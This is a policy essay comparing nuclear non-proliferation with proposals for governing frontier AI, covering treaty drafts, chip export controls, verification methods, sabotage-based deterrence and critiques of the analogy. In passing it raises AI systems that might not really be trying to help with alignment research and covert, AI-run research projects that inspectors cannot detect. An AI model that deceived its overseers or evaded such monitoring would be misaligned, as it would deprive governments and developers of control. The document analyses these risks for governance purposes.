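An inspectorate needs rules to enforce, and advocates of nuclear-style control disagree about what those rules should be. Some would let a group of states keep building frontier AI under common safety standards and deny everyone else the means to build it. Others would stop every state, including the leaders. Both camps borrow from the NPT, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. That promise is the hardest part to copy, because a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons.

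### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, a legal researcher who once worked at OpenAI, adapts Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" to AI. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to found a group whose members make three commitments. They would hold frontier developers on their territory to common standards against catastrophic risks, mainly by testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would cooperate to keep non-members from getting high-risk models.

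A member gives up the freedom to attract AI companies with lax rules, and a rich member also pays for the others. In return, it receives a share of the benefits, continued access to advanced chips, and some assurance that other members follow the same rules. Outsiders face export controls, which could extend from chips to rented computing and the parameters of dangerous models. O'Keefe counts on the leverage of the United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He compares their power to refuse chips with control of highly enriched uranium, though he calls the analogy imperfect because chips have far more harmless uses. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing its supply of chips.

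He doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Under his plan, Chips for Peace, members would negotiate standards in a central organisation and write them into their own laws, and inspectors and fellow members would check the result. He admits that this works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments police them in good faith. A government that builds frontier AI for its own security, or that depends on a national champion, has a reason to be lenient. The NPT avoids this difficulty because it requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. Chips for Peace would require more of its leading members than the NPT did, because their own developers would come under the rules.

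### NPT+

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways of governing technologies with military uses and examines the weak points of each. One example is a small North Carolina drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that control below the level of the state is not enough where someone stands to gain more from a harmful act than they would lose through disapproval. Their NPT+ model combines a non-proliferation regime with norms on how the states that have the technology may use it.

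No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although no treaty that binds the nuclear powers forbids it outright. An AI bargain would follow the nuclear pattern. States without frontier AI would give up trying to build it, and states that have it would accept limits on its use. The states that gave up building it would receive protection more than technology. Suppliers would refuse to sell to states outside the bargain, and governments would pressure those states, as happens to would-be nuclear powers.

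Governing AI would depend more on rules about use than governing nuclear weapons has. Nobody can explode a nuclear weapon unnoticed, but people use frontier models all day, and a state that used one for hacking could deny it. The norm against using nuclear weapons has never needed inspectors to establish whether someone broke it, but an AI norm probably would.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another. National governments would first require companies to give notice of training runs above 10^26 operations, and later to submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain permission. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology. As a penalty, parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would not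 export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not found adequate. Belfield takes this from Article 3 of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards apply to it.

Members would keep a chip registry and accept audits, and in return they could keep buying chips. Belfield notes that a registry could start with reports from only six companies, and that the chips it would cover make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. He also finds chip suppliers easier to organise than nuclear suppliers. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three.

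He expects the threat of refusal to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer must keep buying new ones, while enriched uranium keeps its value in storage. The argument applies well to a state that wants to compete at the frontier, but less well to one that would settle for a model a few years behind, since old chips still work.

Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less compute. He also expects complaints that it divides the world as unfairly as the NPT does, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent the conditions. He thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, and answers the objection that this would antagonize China by arguing that existing export controls already cut China off, whereas the agreement would offer it a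 way back. The NPT is an imperfect precedent for an agreement without China. It survived even though China and France stayed out until 1992, but the two leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, supported it from the start, whereas an AI agreement without China would lack one of the two leading AI powers.

Belfield's last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the big companies would build frontier models together. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run might take 10^29 operations and draw 5 gigawatts, in a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He models the project on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, which the United States led while allies paid and took part. He ranks the joint project against a purely private and a purely American one on seven properties. It comes first on five, including safety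 and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. If it went well, the project would absorb its private rivals, and chip makers might eventually sell their best products to it alone. Its members would then be in much the same position as the five nuclear-weapon states.

The case for all four institutions depends on better models continuing to need more compute. Belfield says this case would be much weaker if algorithms became much more efficient or if developers learned to train models across scattered sites.

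### A treaty to stop everyone

Other researchers and campaigners want every group to stop building. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a worldwide cap on compute proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot". The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the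 website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an almost identical preamble.

The MIRI researchers want to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, while people continue to use what already exists. They think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it before solving alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog, and would brake early because nobody knows where the edge is. The researchers argue that one country cannot halt it alone. By their estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did.

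Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than the NPT, under which nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. Parties to this agreement would promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Article II presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

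Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as initial members. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The council is partly modelled on the IAEA's board, which has 35 member states. The researchers say the narrow membership reflects who leads in AI, and they leave room for other countries to join later.

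The numerical limits are in Articles IV and V.

| Limit | What it covers | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | New training runs, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| 10^23 operations | Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban |
| 10^24 operations | New training runs | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
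| Computing power of 16 H100 chips | Any connected group of AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Chips only in declared sites under monitoring |

The researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The researchers deliberately set it this low because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required its members to scrap dozens of large warships.

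The limit on chips supports the limit on operations. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone with the largest legal group of unmonitored chips could break the main ban only slowly. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger group and bring it into a declared site, and would update their registers every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though a small company might have to move its machines to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

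Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories and bans sales to non-members. Its rules are stricter for chip-making equipment than for chips, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave. Article VII provides for the continuous on-site checks already described and for switching off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

### Why the halt must cover research

Limits on compute become less effective as algorithms become more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, abilities that require 10^26 operations today would require only 10^24 in a little over four years, and the 16 unmonitored chips could perform that many in another two years. Progress can also come suddenly.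 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of average progress. A new approach to AI might need far less compute and make the limits irrelevant.

Lowering the limits every year would not solve the problem for long, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, eventually including ordinary home computers. The MIRI researchers consider this impractical and wrong, and conclude that the agreement must slow the research itself.

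Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips and chipmaking methods. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Applied work in fields such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robotics could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

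The nuclear precedent here is a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech. The precedent is also limited because nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories, while AI research takes place in companies and universities, and much of it is public.

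Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how one government could tell that another was enforcing such a ban. Some evidence suggests that cheating would be hard to detect. One analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had produced around half of them with fewer than 8 H100s, half the number that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to advance the frontier must eventually test at a scale that is easier to detect.

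Other evidence favours the inspectors. The MIRI researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for everyone whose work might matter. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in their laboratories. A gentler nuclear precedent is the international centre that, from 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their knowledge. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

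He lists 28 verification methods and rates a few above the rest. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most likely to expose a secret project. At declared companies, software could review code and flag forbidden experiments without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Inspectors could also examine every large training run for unpublished techniques. A secret team that had made a discovery would want large computers to exploit it, and using it on a monitored computer would expose the team. This method fails if the team has a large hidden data centre.

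That is the case Scher considers hardest, and automation makes it harder. A covert project today needs both expert researchers and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips. Unlike human researchers, copies of an AI system have no careers to trace and no consciences to trouble them. The only offsetting advantage is that intrusive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AI systems than to people. Scher remains uncertain whether a research ban can be verified. He also warns that governments could turn verification tools such as search warrants, workplace surveillance and lie detectors against political opponents or legitimate science.

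### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A party that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection under Article X. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. To offset this, the agreement would give both countries all the data that the technical body collects and leave each to run its own intelligence effort. The agreement would thus depend largely on what the two countries could find out about each other, as Soviet and American arms treaties did.

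Under Article XII, members would normally respond to a proven or imminent violation first with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its equipment by military force. It would have to act proportionately, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once those conditions were met. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

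The NPT contains nothing like this. The MIRI researchers justify the difference by comparing a single superintelligence anywhere to a large-scale thermonuclear war. By that measure the NPT is a poor model, since four states outside it now have nuclear weapons. A treaty that must never fail needs stronger enforcement than the NPT, which has only kept failures few, and stronger enforcement gives governments more reason to refuse to join.

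Withdrawal would also be harder than under the NPT, which requires three months' notice and does not require the departing state to surrender its equipment. This is part of why North Korea could leave as it did. Article XV of the draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still be subject to Article XII after leaving. The researchers admit that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could find, and that North Korea's example is discouraging. Other safeguards they mention are remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and placing important data centres in third countries.

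The halt has no fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had succeeded for several years and experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. Governments would also want strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council can change the agreement only by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt against the other's wishes, and the other could then only try to persuade it or withdraw.

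A common objection is that AI itself could soon do the alignment research, making a long halt unnecessary. The researchers answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on, and that nobody could be confident that either kind was trying to help. The objection is more persuasive if alignment is easier than they believe. Their case for a halt lasting decades rather than years depends on alignment being very hard, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about this. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose working toward the agreement in stages.

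### Sabotage in place of consent

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is a proposal for restraint without a treaty, set out in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival approached a decisive lead in AI, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI. Each power would be ready to disable the other's project, and large data centres are exposed enough to make the threat credible, so neither would try to gain such a lead.

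Nuclear deterrence discourages a state from using weapons it already has by threatening retaliation from forces that would survive the first attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors would instead discourage a state from building an AI system by threatening to attack before it is finished. The closer nuclear parallel is the campaign against Iran's nuclear plants, which included the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. The MIRI researchers cite both as precedents for Article XII. Neither attack ended the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and Iran may yet leave the NPT.

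The draft agreement and the deterrence theory therefore rely on the same last resort. The agreement adds a numerical limit known in advance, inspectors who can report whether anyone has crossed it, and a promise not to retaliate. Under mutual sabotage, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, based on intelligence it might be unable to publish, and the rival might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. The theory has the advantage of needing no signatures, and its supporters can say with some reason that it describes how great powers would behave anyway. The MIRI researchers accept this, writing that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security demands.

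A state that expects to lose an AI race can submit, negotiate or threaten, and Belfield wants to make threats less likely. He argues that a joint project with allies and companies would frighten adversaries less than a purely American one, because those partners would be hard to recruit for a secret surprise attack. The project could also reassure adversaries by sharing its risk assessments with them.

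Like a treaty, sabotage or the threat of it works only against projects that a government knows about. A frontier project that needed few chips would be as hard to deter as to inspect.

### What everyone else would get

The NPT could promise peaceful nuclear technology because physics allows a distinction between civilian and military uses. Fuel at 5 per cent enrichment can run a power station but cannot explode. The distinction was never clean, since reactor fuel is close to bomb material and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Still, a state that wants to make bomb material has to run a large industrial process, which inspectors can look for. Scher points out that the distinction is harder to draw for AI, because more powerful models are also more dangerous.

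O'Keefe proposes sharing the use of the technology but not the technology itself. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, chips reserved for running them, training for their own experts, and money. He calls these benefits compensation for the burdens of the agreement and wants recipients to help design them from the start. He warns that sharing carelessly could defeat the purpose if a state took chips or model parameters and then left the agreement. Access through the internet avoids that risk because the supplier can cut it off, but this also leaves the recipient dependent. Many countries in the Global South already feel that the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of what they promised. They would also compare the offer with China's, which O'Keefe expects to carry fewer conditions, and with open-weight models, which they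 can copy without promising anything.

Belfield's allied project would train the model in a central facility, and licensed organisations in the member countries could then hold copies of its parameters, adapt them and sell access. He likens this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, with the International AI Agency watching for diversion. The comparison does not hold for the power stations, because reactor fuel needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a licensed organisation would hold the complete, copyable model, and a modest amount of further training might remove its safety restrictions. Belfield notes that no AI company's security was yet likely to stop organised criminals, let alone a capable state. His scheme needs every licence holder to be able to stop both.

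Another approach separates uses instead of products. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI and proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. If one model serves both purposes, the cartel would have to monitor how people use it, which is harder than tracking material as nuclear inspectors do.

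The MIRI researchers have the simplest answer, which is to treat existing AI as the peaceful product and forbid whatever would come next. Members could go on running current models on monitored chips, buy new chips for the purpose and develop narrow applications, while non-members would lose their supply. This avoids the inequality that has embittered the NPT, since the leaders would stop too, and the researchers list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. The economic cost would still be enormous. Scher contrasts the ozone treaty of 1987, which restricted a business worth about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company, but the difference is large enough that the point still holds.

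The answer also depends on when governments reach an agreement. In August 2025 the researchers judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor everyday use as well, or allow chips to run only models from an approved list. Scher says the available methods for making a model incapable of such research, or for proving that it is incapable, are unreliable. Until they improve, nobody could be confident about which models belonged on the list.

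## The case against the nuclear comparison

Some scholars reject the nuclear comparison altogether because peaceful AI is difficult to separate from dangerous AI. They accept that AI carries risks and that governments should regulate it. But they think nuclear control relied on features of uranium and the bomb that AI lacks, so governments that copied its institutions would be adopting solutions to a different problem. The dispute continues, and in September 2026 Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies had misdirected AI policy.

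### Scope, inputs and value

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the clearest case against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They first argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every part of the economy. Nuclear physics has peaceful uses too, but nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and concern about weapons dominates its politics. AI is not itself a weapon, and they expect most of its military uses to be tasks such as helping staff make decisions. A model might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might training more physicists, and no government regulates physics degrees as it does weapons. The comparison with degrees understates the problem, since one model can advise thousands of people at once.

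Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary, because export controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes, and smugglers have already taken restricted chips into China. In their view, controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and a finished model is software that companies profit from spreading.

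The last difference is that a first nuclear weapon brings a sudden gain in power, while the value of AI rises by degrees, like that of aircraft or engines. A single crude bomb changes how every other state treats its owner, which is why the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants before Iran had one. An old AI model confers little power. Nuclear non-proliferation therefore has a clear aim, to prevent a state's first bomb, but AI controls have no equivalent. If free models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a state loses little when others deny it the best ones.

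Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could be an exception because it might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large concession because superintelligence is what OpenAI's founders proposed to inspect and what the MIRI researchers want to ban. Here the two sides disagree more about what AI will become than about nuclear history.

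### The line between civil and military use

Two earlier critiques focused on the technology itself. One was Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published in June 2023 by the British institute Chatham House. They argued that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, while AI is software that anyone might use. They doubted that governments could contain it, especially as developers released more models openly.

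Klyman and Piliero added in 2024 that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military work, because power reactors need neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The United States relies on this distinction in its agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, a type well suited to making plutonium. They argued that AI models have no comparable peaceful mode and that the restrictions developers add are cheap to remove.

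The argument also appeals to opponents of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a set of weapons that inspectors can count. In their example, the same model could help with a lawsuit, a fraud and a new protein in one day without changing the inspectors' inventory. According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this example.

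### Which technologies states can control

States agreed to nuclear inspections even though the line between civilian and military use is blurred there too, so a blurred line cannot be the whole explanation. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone does not prevent agreement. In their theory, agreement depends on two properties of the technology.

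They call one of these properties distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell whether a state is doing military or civilian work. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions require different production methods, where states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When military and civilian work are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

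The other property is integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one application can learn about many others. States are then reluctant to allow close inspections, because these would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

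| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships. States can agree if monitoring reveals little else. |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need close inspections and can tolerate them. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements: the "dead zone". |

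American intelligence analysts judged in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme could hardly be told apart from peaceful work. States could still accept close inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also thought inspections would be useful for showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

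This weakens Klyman and Piliero's version of the objection but strengthens the general case against the comparison. Nuclear inspections became acceptable less because the line between civilian and military use was clear than because the industry was isolated, and AI is far from isolated. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. To check that a military system was not posing as a civilian one, inspectors would need to see how it works inside, and what they learned might apply to many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for this reason in their chapter of the Perry World House collection. The one agreement they found in the dead zone, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

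However, the placement of AI is an extrapolation. The 24 technologies exclude those that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and Vaynman and Volpe compare AI to electricity. States have never agreed to limit such technologies, but they had little to gain from doing so. The record therefore contains no good test of whether states would limit a technology that is everywhere when they have strong reasons to do so.

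Technologies can also move between categories as their military and civilian uses become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. By the early 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Each side could tell them apart by satellite, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that limited missiles. Space technology moved the other way, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed once the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite.

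Because the silos were a choice, Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military AI recognisable too. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware and networks. Companies would join to keep selling to governments. This might make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about a civilian model that helps someone design a nerve agent or that its developers cannot control. Supporters of an AI inspectorate worry most about these civilian models.

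### What the critics would do instead

Most of the critics would regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology widely available. Horowitz and Kahn would adapt existing institutions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis also favour the FDA's approach, with release in stages, audits and risk assessments. They would add an international panel to assess the evidence, like the one on climate change.

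Klyman and Piliero look to agreements that restrict behaviour. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to give notice of some of them. Governments could give notice of AI accidents or large training runs. They could also copy the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for its companies' activities. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

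These models suit harms that governments can correct afterwards. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a hacking campaign, but not for the catastrophes that treaty advocates have in mind. Aviation standards also work partly because no country gains from a plane crash, whereas a country might gain from ignoring a limit on AI.

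Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States and its allies should deny chips, chip-making tools and expertise to China and other adversaries. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They reject arms control but still rely on the premise that governments can restrict the supply of AI's inputs. Horowitz and Kahn disagree with that premise, holding that AI has no input that governments can reliably withhold.

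### The optimists' replies

The usual answer to the argument from scope is that the main proposals cover only the largest AI projects and leave ordinary software alone. Nuclear technology also has many uses, and Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that the IAEA's work extends to medicine, agriculture and law enforcement. The answer works only for dangers confined to the largest systems. It may hold for superintelligence, which its advocates expect to emerge from the biggest projects, but smaller systems are enough for fraud and propaganda.

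Optimists also argue that governments can set a threshold where no natural one exists. Uranium enrichment is a continuous scale, and the 20 per cent mark that defines highly enriched uranium is partly a convention. A limit on computing operations, or a test for dangerous abilities, could serve the same purpose for AI. Such a limit need not separate civilian from military work. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban training above a certain size whatever the purpose. This would remove much of the detection problem, but it would also give up the peaceful benefits of larger models.

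Unlike the uranium mark, a compute limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts monitoring training compute for now, because a large run gives evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect this to work permanently, partly because some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer. He considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and accept monitoring, but continue to build.

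Even that bargain would reveal secrets. Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are big and fixed, but one site may serve retailers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the military. Its records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks lie. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a state worried about spying supplies less data, the gaps raise more doubt about cheating, and domestic opponents then demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Those talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

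Advocates of a treaty can argue that superintelligence would be as decisive as the bomb. If they are right, AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely, but agreement may become harder. Daley notes that a leader who expects a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe likewise think their cartel could work only if secret cheating brought no large or lasting gain. To overcome this problem, leaders would have to fear the technology itself more than losing the race.

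Others defend the comparison without claiming a close resemblance, as Hatz does. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, thinks that AI verification can draw on the history of nuclear verification, and wants technical preparation to begin before the politics are favourable. Backovsky and Bryson draw lessons from the IAEA as an organisation, crediting its success to independence, legitimacy and technical skill. They recall that its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States in 2003 over Iraq's alleged weapons. An AI agency would need the same qualities. Critics could accept all of this and still deny that such an agency could usefully inspect anything.

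### What evidence could settle

Better measurement would not answer some of the objections. A general-purpose model will always have harmful uses alongside harmless ones, and its owner can always copy it. Governments therefore cannot freely share a peaceful version of AI, as the NPT provides for nuclear technology, or recover a model after its release. These objections do not rule out limits on who builds the next model. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control access to the necessary chips, but that preventing a finished model from spreading is nearly impossible.

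Other objections depend on facts that researchers can check, such as whether rivals can obtain advanced chips, whether the best models still need very large training runs, and how far free models trail the leading ones. But until someone builds superintelligence, nobody can test the claim that it would be decisive.

Letting inspectors confirm compliance without learning much else is partly an engineering problem. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, though nobody has shown that their method would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state. He wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test possible systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. The nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification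 system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to move much faster.

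## Does the most capable AI still need few developers and very large computers?

The optimistic argument assumes that few organisations can build a frontier model and that each model takes a great deal of computing power. Both assumptions can be measured, and the evidence on them improved in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures they had long kept secret. Few developers lead the field, as the argument requires, but the best models no longer depend so clearly on enormous training runs.

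### Who can build a frontier model

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave its top score, 58, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Four developers, three American and one Chinese, were therefore within five points of one another.

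A larger group of developers is close behind the leaders. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among the developers whose models Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Amazon's Ergo about six months behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI includes Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI in its capability data. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a comparison of 324 open-weight models, adds MiniMax to the group.

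| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, October 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Moonshot |
| Close behind | Amazon, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Z.ai |

The total of twelve is approximate. It includes xAI on the evidence of its Grok 4 model from July 2025, and a stricter cut-off would remove several other companies. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts only four substantial providers of closed models (those with private parameters) and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. On any of these counts, the premise that there are few developers holds for now, and two governments have legal authority over every company in the table.

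Money, chips, staff and data all limit the number of frontier developers, and money matters mostly because it buys the other three. According to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, a Chinese news summary, Altman says that OpenAI first lacked ideas, then chips, then good data, and that chips are again its main constraint. He adds that the checks before one large training run now use as much compute as training an entire model did 18 months earlier.

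Chips also limit a developer after training. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters within days so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines. A company short of chips can therefore still put a leading model into wide use.

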